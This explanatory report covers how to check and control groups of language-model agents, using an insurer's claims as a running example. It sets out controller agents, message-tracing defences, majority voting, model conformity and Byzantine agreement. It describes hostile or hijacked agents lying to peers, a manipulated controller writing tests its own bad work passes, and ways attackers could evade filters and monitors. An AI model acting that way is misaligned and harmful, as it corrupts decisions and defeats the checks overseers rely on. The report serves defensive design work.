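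Controllers caught some kinds of error better than others. Single agents failed to use information they already had in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, and centralised groups in 8.3%. Calculation errors fell much less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. For those errors, a program that adds up receipts would be a better use of the insurer's money. When workers could also write to each other directly, misunderstandings and clashes over tasks rose from 1.8% to 12.4%.

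The controller also does not need to be the strongest model in the group. Kim and colleagues paired stronger and weaker models from the same company on web research tasks. For all three companies, a weaker controller with stronger workers beat the reverse, though only by 2 to 5 tasks in 100. These results measure ordinary accuracy, so they do not show that a weak controller would be hard to manipulate.

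### What a fallible controller can achieve

Suppose a complex claim involves ten subtasks, each with a 5% chance of error, and any uncorrected error makes the result wrong. If the errors are independent, all ten subtasks succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, so the claim fails 40.1% of the time. A controller that corrects 75% of errors reduces the chance of error per subtask to 1.25% and the claim's failure rate to 11.8%.

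Controllers also make mistakes of their own. If this one spoils a finished claim 2% of the time, the failure rate is 13.6%. In general, for k subtasks with error rate p, a controller that catches a share c of errors and spoils the result with probability q gives

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − (1 − c)p)ᵏ.

The failure rate cannot fall below q, however good the controller is at catching other agents' errors. The stage at which the controller errs also matters. If it has a 2% chance of spoiling each subtask, and not just the finished claim, the failure rate is 28.0%. At 3.8% per subtask, the group does no better than without a controller.

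The assumption that the controller catches 75% of errors matters most, and the evidence for it is mixed. Huang and colleagues' Inspector, used alone, recovered 76% and 95% of the performance lost to planted faults. Kim and colleagues found a much smaller effect on natural errors, with groups whose agents checked each other's work, with or without a controller, making 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents. Cutting the error rate of each subtask by that much would lower the overall failure rate only from 40.1% to 32.6%.

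The gap probably exists because Huang and colleagues planted errors in work that the model could often do correctly. Natural errors occur where the model is weak, and a controller with the same base model is likely to be weak there too. Results from planted errors therefore probably overstate the share of natural errors a controller will catch.

### When the controller is wrong

The main objection to a controller is that every agent below it depends on it. If it misunderstands a claim, it can give all three assessors the same wrong instructions, and an attacker who manipulates it gains influence over the whole group. The clearest evidence is from Xie and colleagues' tests of star-shaped groups, in which an error in the hub reached every agent.

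In tests by Huang and colleagues, faults in agents higher in the hierarchy did more harm, but by only 4 or 5 points. In CAMEL, one agent gives instructions and the other carries them out. The pair scored 62.2 on programming with no fault, 29.3 when the agent carrying out instructions was faulty, and 25.3 when the agent giving them was. In MetaGPT, a faulty programmer lowered the score from 50.0 to 26.8, and a faulty product manager, who sets the requirements, lowered it to 22.0. Huang and colleagues suggest that CAMEL's junior agent has trouble recognising bad instructions because its role is to follow them.

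They also corrupted two agents at once in AgentVerse. When they altered the agents' messages, the score on the arithmetic problems was 14 with a faulty solver and critic and 12 with a faulty solver and planner, a difference of one problem. When they altered the agents' instructions, the scores were 14 and 2, which is much stronger evidence that a bad planner is dangerous. However, the paper reports no test with a faulty judge in MAD, the hierarchy that had resisted faulty workers best.

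**Structured handoffs.** A fixed form for every handover limits what a confused controller can pass on. The form might require the claim number, the question to answer, the policy clause and a link to the customer's letter. An assessor can then read the letter instead of relying on the controller's account of it. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) proposes a stricter version, in which every input and output has a declared type and the software connects them only if their types match. The benefit depends on the task. In Barrak's chains, a structured format greatly improved performance on programming but hardly affected it on logic questions.

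**Fixed rules.** Huang and colleagues' results show that a fixed program can catch the errors its rules cover but miss others. Self-collaboration runs its code through a compiler, which rejects anything that breaks the rules of the programming language. When the planted errors broke those rules, the score fell only from 76.2 to 75.6. It fell to 40.9 when the errors left the code valid but made it do the wrong thing. For the insurer, a rule requiring human approval for household claims above $5,000 would have stopped the carpet payment whatever the controller decided, but it would not stop an inflated invoice for $4,000.

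**Checking the result against the original task** is the most direct remedy for the carpet claim. Just before payment, a separate check compares the amount with the customer's letter and ignores everything the agents wrote in between. This works even if the controller caused the error, as long as the controller doesn't choose which documents the checker sees. The checker shouldn't see the controller's explanation either. In all six of Huang and colleagues' systems, agents could accept faulty code because of a reassuring comment. Someone other than the controller should also write the acceptance criteria, because a manipulated controller could set a test that its own bad work passes.

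**A second controller.** Banu compares a second controller to a biological circuit that responds only when two signals agree, so that an action needs a second, independent approval. In the example with ten subtasks, suppose the second controller catches 75% of the errors that the first one missed but also spoils 2% of finished claims. The failure rate falls from 13.6% to 6.9%. If both controllers miss the same errors, however, the second only adds its own mistakes, and the failure rate rises to 15.3%. The second controller should therefore use a different model and read the original documents. It will also raise the number of false alarms. If each controller independently rejects 5% of sound claims, the pair rejects nearly 10%.

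The insurer can combine these remedies. Judging by the carpet claim, it makes sense to start with fixed rules and the comparison with the letter, because they take little effort and do not depend on the controller's judgement. A second controller makes most sense for large or unusual claims. Narrow permissions help in every case, because a controller that cannot release money itself can do less harm when it fails.

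### Tracing claims from message to message

Xie and colleagues built a controller that only checks what agents tell each other and does not assign work. This software layer intercepts every message without changing the links between the agents. A language model first splits each message into single statements, such as "the policy covers flood damage". The layer records every statement, its source, and which other statements it supports or contradicts. It then compares each new statement with those it has already confirmed.

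The layer passes on a statement that follows from confirmed ones. If a statement contradicts them, the layer returns it to its sender with the evidence against it and an instruction to rewrite the message. After a limited number of attempts, the layer drops the statement so that the group can continue. If the record neither supports nor contradicts the statement, the layer's response depends on its mode. The mode that uses the least compute passes the statement on with a warning and never treats it as confirmed. The balanced mode looks up such statements only when they come from influential agents such as the hub, while the strict mode looks up all of them.

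Xie and colleagues tested the layer on a chain (MetaGPT), a fully connected group (AutoGen) and a star (LangGraph), each with a false claim planted in its messages. They compared it with agents that review their own output, a filter that judges whole messages (AGrail) and a guard that controls only which agent may act next. A run counts as safe if the final output is usable and free of the false claim. The last two columns cover safe runs only. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads or writes.

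| Defence | False claim absent from final output | Safe runs | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Tracing, cheapest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Tracing, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Tracing, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Routing guard | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |

AGrail and the routing guard kept the false claim out of most final outputs, but mainly by preventing the group from finishing its work. The tracing layer can remove one statement and let the rest of the message through, which probably explains much of its advantage. When Xie and colleagues turned off the step that splits messages into statements, only 40% of outputs were free of the false claim.

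The layer's power to block messages was even more important. Without it, the layer still checked statements and issued warnings, using about 35,000 tokens per run, but the warnings had almost no effect on what the other agents did. Only 3.1% of outputs were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence at all.

According to the paper's abstract, the layer prevented final infection in at least 89% of runs across its modes. That figure is the average for the mode that uses the fewest resources, and results were much worse in some settings. In LangGraph, that mode kept out one type of disguised false claim in only 58.3% of runs. Against another type, all three modes succeeded in 76.7% of runs, so the strict mode's additional checking did not improve the result.

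An unprotected group used about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds per run. The layer roughly tripled token use in its lightest mode and multiplied it by about eight in its strict mode, and runs took about four to five times as long. A delay of two or three minutes hardly matters for a household claim, but it would for a customer waiting in a chat. The strict mode produced 5 more safe runs in 100 than the lightest mode but used nearly three times as many tokens. For most claims, the insurer would do better to use the lightest mode and put the saved tokens towards checking final payments against the letters.

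The layer can also fail in the same way as any other controller. It checks uncertain statements against a reference collection that Xie and colleagues assembled, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. An insurer would need an equally reliable collection of policies, letters and invoices. If a forged waiver got into that collection, the layer would confirm the waiver's false statement and then pass every repetition of it. Xie and colleagues did not test the layer against attackers who watch how it responds and adjust their messages.

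## Using votes to check an answer

The simplest way to use agreement as a check is to have several agents answer the same question separately and let a trusted program count the answers. The program can check whether two of the insurer's three assessors agree without understanding the claim, but it needs a rule for when two answers match. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which argues for checking models' reasoning by whether different models agree, compares mathematical answers by symbolic equality, so 1/2 and 0.5 would count as the same answer. Amounts of money are just as easy to compare, but two paragraphs on why a policy excludes a claim are harder. Checking by agreement is much harder without a trusted counter, because a hostile agent can tell different agents different things.

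### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose n agents choose between two options, such as paying and refusing. If n is odd and each agent errs independently with probability p, then

P(majority wrong) = Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k agents err. With five agents that each err 10% of the time, exactly three err in 0.81% of cases, exactly four in 0.045% and all five in 0.001%. The majority is therefore wrong 0.86% of the time.

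The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that adding voters to such a vote pushes the majority's error rate towards zero if each voter is wrong less than half the time, and towards 100% if each is wrong more than half the time. For example, five agents that each err 60% of the time produce a wrong majority 68% of the time. The condition is weaker when there are many possible answers, because wrong votes can be split between them. If three assessors misread a claim in three different ways, each wrong answer gets only one vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that a large enough group of independent agents will probably pick the right answer if it is each agent's single most likely answer, even if each agent gives it less than half the time.

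A hostile voter reduces the number of honest errors a majority vote can tolerate. If an attacker controls one of the five agents and always votes for the wrong option, the majority is wrong whenever at least two of the four honest agents err, which happens 5.2% of the time. In a group of three with one hostile agent, a single honest error is enough, and the majority is wrong 19% of the time. That is worse than relying on one agent known to be honest, which would be wrong 10% of the time, but better than picking one of the three at random, which would be wrong 40% of the time.

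### Errors that voters share

All of this depends on errors being independent. Suppose, using invented rates, that every agent makes the same mistake on 6% of tasks, perhaps because they all misread the same kind of clause. If each agent still errs on 10% of tasks in total, it errs separately on about 4.3% of the remaining tasks.

| Voters | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if all agents share errors on 6% of tasks |
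|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 6.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 6.0% |

A vote among five agents removes nearly all the errors they make independently but none of the errors they share, so adding more voters would improve the answer very little.

Real models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one dataset, covering 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In another, covering 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

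Those percentages describe cases where two models are both wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often recent models err on the same items. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Independent errors would give a correlation of 0, and models that always erred together would give 1. The invented rates in the illustration above give a correlation of 0.57, so they are plausible.

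Hossain and colleagues convert a correlation ρ among n voters into an effective number of independent voters, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). The three judges count as 1.41 independent voters, and at this correlation no number of judges would count as more than 1.8. The judges' majority was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than the average judge's 92%. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, it was right 68% of the time, worse than the average judge's 71%.

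Copies of one model do even worse. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities. Errors correlated at 0.59 between different models and 0.91 between two answers from the same model. By the same formula, thirty answers from different models are equivalent to 1.65 independent answers, and thirty from one model are equivalent to 1.1. The insurer's three assessors are copies built to one specification, so their agreement might be little better evidence than one assessor's opinion.

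The correlation between pairs of voters still doesn't show how often all the voters are wrong at once. When they are, no way of choosing among their answers can find the right one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Any smaller group of these models would fail together at least as often as the whole set.

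Voting can also discard a correct answer that one member gave. On a harder set of questions, Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models, and the majority scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in a larger group. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. Models that were wrong on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

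Some of these shared errors are mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed, and found cases where the models agreed because the test was flawed. Flawed tests probably don't explain most of the correlation. In the study of small models, an audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the average error per question by only about 5%.

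### Agents that follow the majority

Agents can share errors without communicating. If they see each other's answers first, they may also conform, dropping their own answer for the one most others give. The psychologist Solomon Asch showed this in people in the 1950s by having them judge the length of lines after others had unanimously given a wrong answer.

In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted the experiment for four families of small models. For factual questions, they kept only those a model answered correctly alone, then asked them again after showing it the same wrong answer from up to nine participants. The models conformed more as the number of participants grew. When the participants gave a mixture of wrong answers, a Llama model's accuracy hardly fell, so unanimity caused the drop. That model also conformed more in subjects where it was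 less accurate (correlation −0.78 across 57 subjects). This makes a group check less useful, because agents are most likely to conform on the questions where independent opinions would help most.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models on 3,299 reasoning questions, with six scripted agents answering before the model. Its conformity rate is the share of questions that a model gets right alone but wrong in the group. When the six agents gave a wrong answer, the rate averaged 23.5% for the largest models of five series, ranging from 10.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 39.7% for Gemma 2 27B. The average rose to 31.3% when the scripted agents had answered correctly in earlier rounds. A hijacked assessor with a good record could therefore be more persuasive than one with no record.

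In another test, the six agents were wrong in the early rounds and right in the last one. The models then gave wrong answers to 47.2% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Weng and colleagues also call this a conformity rate, but a model that rejects a correct majority is showing distrust.

These models are now old, but Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, found conformity in six current ones, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They had each model fill the blank in ten sentences 100 times, then choose between two words after reading that other participants had all picked the one it produced less often. If the model sometimes produced that word on its own, one participant raised the share of answers choosing it by an average of 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by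 49, with most of the increase coming from the first five. If the word had a quite different meaning from the one the model usually produced, even ten participants had no effect.

More than one word can fit a blank, so switching answers was not always a mistake. Even so, colleagues who propose $1,600 for a $1,400 carpet may sway the insurer's assessor more easily than colleagues who propose $14,000, and a careful fraudster would choose the smaller exaggeration.

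### Voting before and after discussion

Discussion could still be worthwhile if agents corrected more errors than they spread. Choi and colleagues compared a vote on five agents' first answers with the result after the same agents had debated. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks for two small models.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
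| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Open debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Open debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Debate through a central agent, five rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

The vote on first answers was best on average for both models and needed no further model calls. Qwen's results varied widely between tasks, however. On simple arithmetic, its first vote scored 99% and the vote after two rounds of open debate scored 76%. On the five benchmarks left after excluding the two in mathematics, Qwen scored slightly higher after debate, at 70.3% against 69.1% for the first vote. Llama's first vote was still ahead on those five, at 66.1% against 64.7%.

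Choi and colleagues explain the weak results with a model in which each agent holds some degree of belief in every possible answer. The probability that an agent gives an answer equals its belief in that answer, and after each round it adds the other agents' answers to its evidence. Suppose three agents each give the right answer 70% of the time. On average, 70% of the answers they read are right, so their average belief in the right answer stays at 70%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Individual debates drift towards right or wrong answers by chance, but discussion doesn't systematically move agents towards the right answer. A vote on the three first answers, by contrast, is right 78% of the time.

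The proof assumes that agents count their colleagues' answers without judging the reasons for them. If one assessor points to a clause that the others overlooked and they check it, the average belief can move towards the right answer. Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct answers more influence than wrong ones, but in practice that requires some way to tell which answers are correct.

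### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) makes the most optimistic claims for voting. Six Sigma is a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The paper's starting point is that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error only 36.6% of the time.

Their system splits a task into steps small enough that each has one correct answer. Five agents, ideally running on different models, attempt each step. A program groups answers with similar meanings and selects the largest group, and a language model picks the best answer within it. If the vote is too divided, the system adds agents in batches of four, up to a total of 13. Later steps receive only the winning answer. Splitting the task doesn't itself reduce the error rate per step, but it makes answers easier to compare. The grouping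 needs care because such a program may score two texts as very similar when they differ only in whether the amount is $1,400 or $14,000.

Patel and colleagues report that voting reduces errors from 5% per step to 0.11% with five agents and to 3.4 per million with up to 13. According to an appendix, these figures follow directly from the binomial formula for majorities given above. They are therefore calculations that assume independent errors, though the paper presents them as results from three business uses. For 13 agents, the formula gives about 1.0 per million, not 3.4.

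The calculation also doesn't match the procedure, which starts with five agents and adds more only after a divided vote. If a 4–1 or 5–0 majority is enough to stop, and agents that err all give the same wrong answer, five independent agents reach a wrong majority of that size 30 times per million steps, and no further agents join to correct it.

Correlation does far more damage. Patel and colleagues estimate that using different models reduces the error correlation to 0.08, well below the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured for GPT, Claude and Grok. They also give a formula for correlated voters:

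P(error) ≤ (1 − ρ)P(independent) + ρp.

With ρ at 0.08 and p at 5%, this allows an error rate of 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. The paper concludes that the design tolerates a correlation of about 0.99, apparently because of an algebra mistake. By its own formula, 13 agents can guarantee at most 3.4 errors per million only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

An error rate of 0.4% would be much better than 5%, so repeated votes on small steps may be worthwhile where errors really are scattered. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias all the agents share. The insurer should not use 3.4 per million to decide how many claims a person needs to review.

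### Choosing the voters and the procedure

Using different base models helps only if they fail on different tasks, and switching providers doesn't guarantee that. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different providers and at 0.40 between three Gemini models. The evidence on model families is mixed, since *Hidden Clones* (2026) found higher correlations within families (0.67) than across them (0.53) for models that handle images as well as text.

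Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading models and small open-weight ones, at 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones roughly doubled the effective number of voters, from 1.88 to 3.83, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A majority vote among just GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate, at 93.3%. Chen found that combining three different models of similar accuracy beat combining three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. The insurer should therefore look for models that are about equally accurate on its own claims and check whether they fail on the same ones. It could give the better models more weight, but that requires a record of how they have performed.

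Sealing the first answers is an easier improvement. Each assessor submits its amount before it can see the others, and the program counts these first amounts even if a discussion follows. This prevents conformity from affecting the count, but it does not remove errors that the models already share. If the vote is split, the assessors can still discuss it to find the clause or document that caused the disagreement.

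If agents must see each other's answers, an assigned dissenter may help. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, models conformed less when one participant gave a different wrong answer from the rest, especially Gemma and Llama models. But when Weng and colleagues added a single dissenter, conformity in one large Qwen model rose from about 30% to 40%. Asking models to double-check their answers lowered Llama 3 70B's conformity rate from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen's from 30.5% to 45.0%. It seems safer for the insurer's dissenter to point to specific documents and have no vote, because an agent told to disagree will also disagree with correct assessments.

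Evidence from outside the group can catch errors that no arrangement of voters will, such as the wrong amount in the carpet claim, which only the customer's letter reveals. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends using human review and rule-based checks alongside models, and suggests treating unanimous answers on unfamiliar or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign. But most unanimous answers on routine claims will be correct, so staff should review only a random sample of those.

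Settled claims with known answers also let the insurer estimate in advance whether a vote is worthwhile. Chen shows that a vote can raise accuracy above the best model's by at most that model's error rate minus the rate at which all the models are wrong. Suppose the best assessor is wrong on 7% of 300 settled claims and all three are wrong on the same 5%. Even a perfect method of choosing among their answers would raise accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

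### Which answers facts can settle

How far the insurer can check a vote depends on the question.

| Question about a claim | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Do the receipts add up to the amount claimed? | A short program |
| Does the payment match what the customer asked for? | The customer's letter |
| How much will the repair cost? | The final invoice, some weeks later |
| Does an unclear clause cover this loss? | No document in the file; a person or a court has to decide |

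A direct test is better than a vote for checking sums and software, though a vote can still choose which answer to test first. Forecasts, such as estimates of repair costs, can be checked only once the outcome is known, but over time these checks show whether the assessors tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini with 568 known outcomes and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. It cites values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

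Results from multiple-choice tests may make voting look safer than it is for open questions, such as when an assessor has to explain whether a policy covers a loss. In Chen's tests, at least one model got each graduate-level science question right when the questions came with answer options. When Chen removed the options from 79 of them and had a panel of models grade the replies, there were 10 that no model answered correctly.

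When a clause is unclear, agreement among the assessors shows only that the models read it the same way. Disagreement is more useful because it identifies claims that a person should check. In an example from Patel and colleagues, five agents split 3–2 on whether the severity of a reported security flaw was critical or high. Adding four more agents made the vote 6–3 for critical, but the system still sent the case to a human because the first vote had been so close.

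## Reaching agreement when some agents are hostile

A company that runs all its own agents can usually let a trusted program count their votes. Counting is harder when nobody can supply a program that everyone trusts. Suppose a storm damages an apartment block that several insurers cover jointly, and each insurer's agent reports whether its own survey supports repairing or rebuilding. No insurer wants a competitor's program to count the reports, so the agents send them directly to one another. A hostile agent can then report "repair" to one agent and "rebuild" to another, so that honest agents reach different results even if each counts correctly.

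### Why three agents cannot cope with one liar

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) reduces this problem to one sender and several receivers. All honest receivers must record the same report, and if the sender is honest, that must be the report it sent. If both conditions hold as each agent takes its turn as sender, the honest agents all have the same list of reports, and any fixed rule for counting them gives the same result.

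Three agents can't meet both conditions if one of them may be hostile. Suppose insurer A's agent sends its report to the agents of B and C, which then tell each other what they received. If A is honest and C is hostile, A may tell both of them "repair" while C tells B that A said "rebuild". B must record "repair", because an honest sender sent it. If A is hostile instead, it may tell B "repair" and C "rebuild", which C honestly passes on to B. B has received the same messages as in the first case, so it must again record "repair". By the same reasoning, C must record "rebuild", because it can't rule out that A is honest and B is lying. The two honest agents then record different reports from the same sender. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments of this kind, which have also seemed to prove false results, and refer them to a rigorous proof.

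Adding a fourth agent solves the problem. A sends its report to B, C and D. Each of them passes what it received to the other two, then records the majority version among the three it holds. If A is honest and D lies, B has two true versions and one false one. If A is the liar, then B, C and D are honest and hold the same three versions, so they record the same thing, using an agreed default if no version has a majority.

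A group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f hostile agents this way. If 3f were enough, three agents could each imitate a third of such a group and reach agreement even when one of the three is hostile, which is impossible. If a trusted counter tallies the votes, the group needs only 2f + 1 voters, because f + 1 honest agents that agree will outvote f hostile ones.

| Hostile agents (f) | Agents needed with a trusted counter | Agents needed without one | Messages to share one agent's report without a counter |
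|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 156 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 3,609 |

The last column follows from Lamport and colleagues' original method. Each agent has to use this method to share its own report. Ordinary software can send the messages without model calls, and later protocols need far fewer messages.

Digital signatures remove the need for the extra agents. If every report carries a signature that nobody can forge, B and C can show each other what A signed, and two conflicting reports signed by A prove that A lied. Lamport and colleagues prove that honest agents can then record the same reports no matter how many members are hostile, as long as messages arrive within a known time. The vote still needs an honest majority, so the requirement falls back to 2f + 1 agents. Companies that share a platform can issue signing keys to their agents, so three insurers could tolerate one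 liar.

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

These protocols ensure that honest agents use the same reports, but they can't make the reports true. Discussing computer hardware, Lamport and colleagues note that if a faulty sensor supplies a meaningless reading, a solution to the generals' problem guarantees only that every processor uses the same reading.

In the carpet claim, for example, all three assessors record the same wrong amount. The group therefore has liveness, and its decision is valid in the sense used so far because an honest agent proposed it, but the insurer still overpays. Even a perfect protocol would not have helped here, nor would it help with errors that similar models share.

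Researchers also define validity in different ways, so two papers can report rates of "valid agreement" that measure different things. Feng, Zhang and colleagues study a strict version in which the result must be the option with the most votes from non-faulty members. They prove that this condition has its own limit on how many faulty members a group can tolerate. The insurers probably want this strict condition for a choice between repairing and rebuilding, because a group could satisfy the looser one by settling on an option that only one honest agent supported.

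### Models that try to agree by talking

The classical results assume that honest members follow a fixed procedure exactly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested language models that have to reach agreement through conversation instead. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50 and has no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent proposes a number with a short justification, reads the other proposals, and votes to stop or continue. The run ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, and it fails if that hasn't happened after 50 rounds. Agreement counts as valid if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

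Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 simulations without any hostile agent, and only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B, and it fell as groups grew. Many of the failed runs timed out. A program could easily solve the task by having every agent announce its starting number and then adopt the lowest one announced. A group with no hostile members would then agree every time within two rounds. The models had the information to do this but no shared rule for using it.

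Warning agents about possible traitors made valid agreement less likely, even though there were no traitors. Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% without it, and the runs with the warning took about twice as long. This probably overstates the effect of the warning alone, because the comparison group's instructions, printed in the appendix, said that everyone was honest and that the agents should trust one another. A neutral instruction might give a result somewhere in between. The result still matters to designers, because a general warning about malicious agents is an easy and tempting defence to add.

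Berdoz and colleagues then grouped eight honest Qwen3-14B agents with one to four hostile ones and ran each combination 25 times. Even one hostile agent sharply reduced the success rate. Most failures were timeouts, and the honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number. An attacker would therefore find it much easier to delay a payment in a group like this than to inflate one. The insurers would need a rule for what happens when their agents don't agree in time, and a default that favours one party would give that party a reason to cause delays.

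Some of the timeouts come from the stopping rule, which requires two-thirds of all agents, including hostile ones, to vote to stop. The hostile agents' instructions described voting to continue as usually the best choice. If they never vote to stop, the honest agents have to supply all the votes needed.

| Hostile agents | Group size | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents that can hold out without blocking the stop |
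|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

With three or four hostile agents, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round. A single unsure agent keeps the group going, even if all eight already hold the same number. Contradictory instructions may have added to the doubt. According to one passage given to honest agents, all agents had to propose the same value to win, while according to another, only the honest ones had to. An agent that followed the first passage would keep waiting for hostile agents that were never going to conform.

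The stopping rule can't explain the failures in runs without hostile agents, because six votes out of eight were enough to stop those runs. The experiments also don't test the 3f + 1 bound, because hostile agents had to send the same message to everyone, which removes the difficulty that makes the bound necessary. Berdoz and colleagues used only one hostile strategy and two fairly small models from one family, so stronger models may do considerably better. The results are still a good reason not to leave the procedure to models of any size when a short program can carry it out.

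### Dropping the highest and lowest values

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, kept the conversation but put a simple program between the agents. They used 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and added hostile agents that pushed some proposals up and others down. The agents again had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each run lasted a fixed number of rounds, with no vote to stop, and succeeded if all honest agents held the same number at the end. Anand and Pappas call this "valid" agreement even if no honest agent started with that number, which is a weaker condition than Berdoz and colleagues use.

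With 15 honest agents, a suitable procedure can in theory tolerate up to seven hostile ones, but the unaided models failed in every trial with six, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. They also failed in some trials with no hostile agents, which confirms that the stopping rule in the other experiment was only part of the problem.

The program sorts the proposals an agent receives, removes the f highest and the f lowest, and passes the rest to the model, which chooses its next number from them. When f equalled the number of hostile agents, the honest agents agreed in nearly 100% of trials. A designer seldom knows that number, so Anand and Pappas also fixed f at 6 and varied the number of hostile agents, running ten trials for each case.

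| Hostile agents present | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter, f = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The top row shows that the filter does more than remove hostile values. With 15 honest agents and f at 6, it discards about 12 of the 15 proposals and leaves the model with a few similar numbers from the middle. Much of its benefit may come from giving the agents less to disagree about. That helps in this game, where any number will do. But the insurers care which number the group picks, and the filter discards most of their surveys.

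Suppose seven agents estimate the cost of repairing the apartment block, in thousands of dollars, as 12, 14, 15, 15, 16, 49 and 50. The last two estimates come from hostile agents. With f set to 2, the filter drops the two lowest estimates, 12 and 14, and the two highest, 49 and 50, leaving 15, 15 and 16. These three average 15.3, compared with 24.4 for all seven estimates and 14.4 for the five honest ones.

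If the hostile agents instead both propose 12, the sorted list is 12, 12, 12, 14, 15, 15, 16. The filter removes two honest values at the top and leaves 12, 14 and 15, which average 13.7. The hostile agents have lowered the estimate by about $1,700 compared with the first example, using a figure that an honest agent also proposed. Two proposals of zero would have left the same three values, so with the filter in place an extreme lie achieves no more than a moderate one and is much easier to notice.

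If at most f agents are hostile, the filter guarantees that every surviving value lies between the lowest and highest honest values. For a value above the honest range to survive, the filter would have to drop f values above it, and all f + 1 of these values would have to come from hostile agents. The guarantee gives more protection when the honest agents agree closely. If honest estimates run from $12,000 to $16,000, an attacker has little room to distort the result, but if they run from $10,000 to $50,000, the guarantee offers very little protection.

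Anand and Pappas tested the filter only against a weak attack, in which the hostile agents did not know about the filter and aimed for the ends of the scale, where it removes values automatically. The filter kept working with more hostile agents than the theory allows because the attack was weak. They concede that an adversary whose values stayed within the honest agents' range could evade it. In a network where agents heard only from their neighbours, the filter added little because the agents already agreed most of the time without it.

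### Scoring written answers

A filter for written answers has to work on numbers attached to them, because text can't be sorted from lowest to highest. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) uses quality scores in a system called DecentLLMs. Worker agents answer a question separately, and evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it invents facts or contradicts itself. For each answer, the system combines the evaluators' scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Each evaluator pulls this point towards its own scores with equal strength, however far away they are, so a hostile evaluator gains little by exaggerating. The system chooses the answer with the highest combined score.

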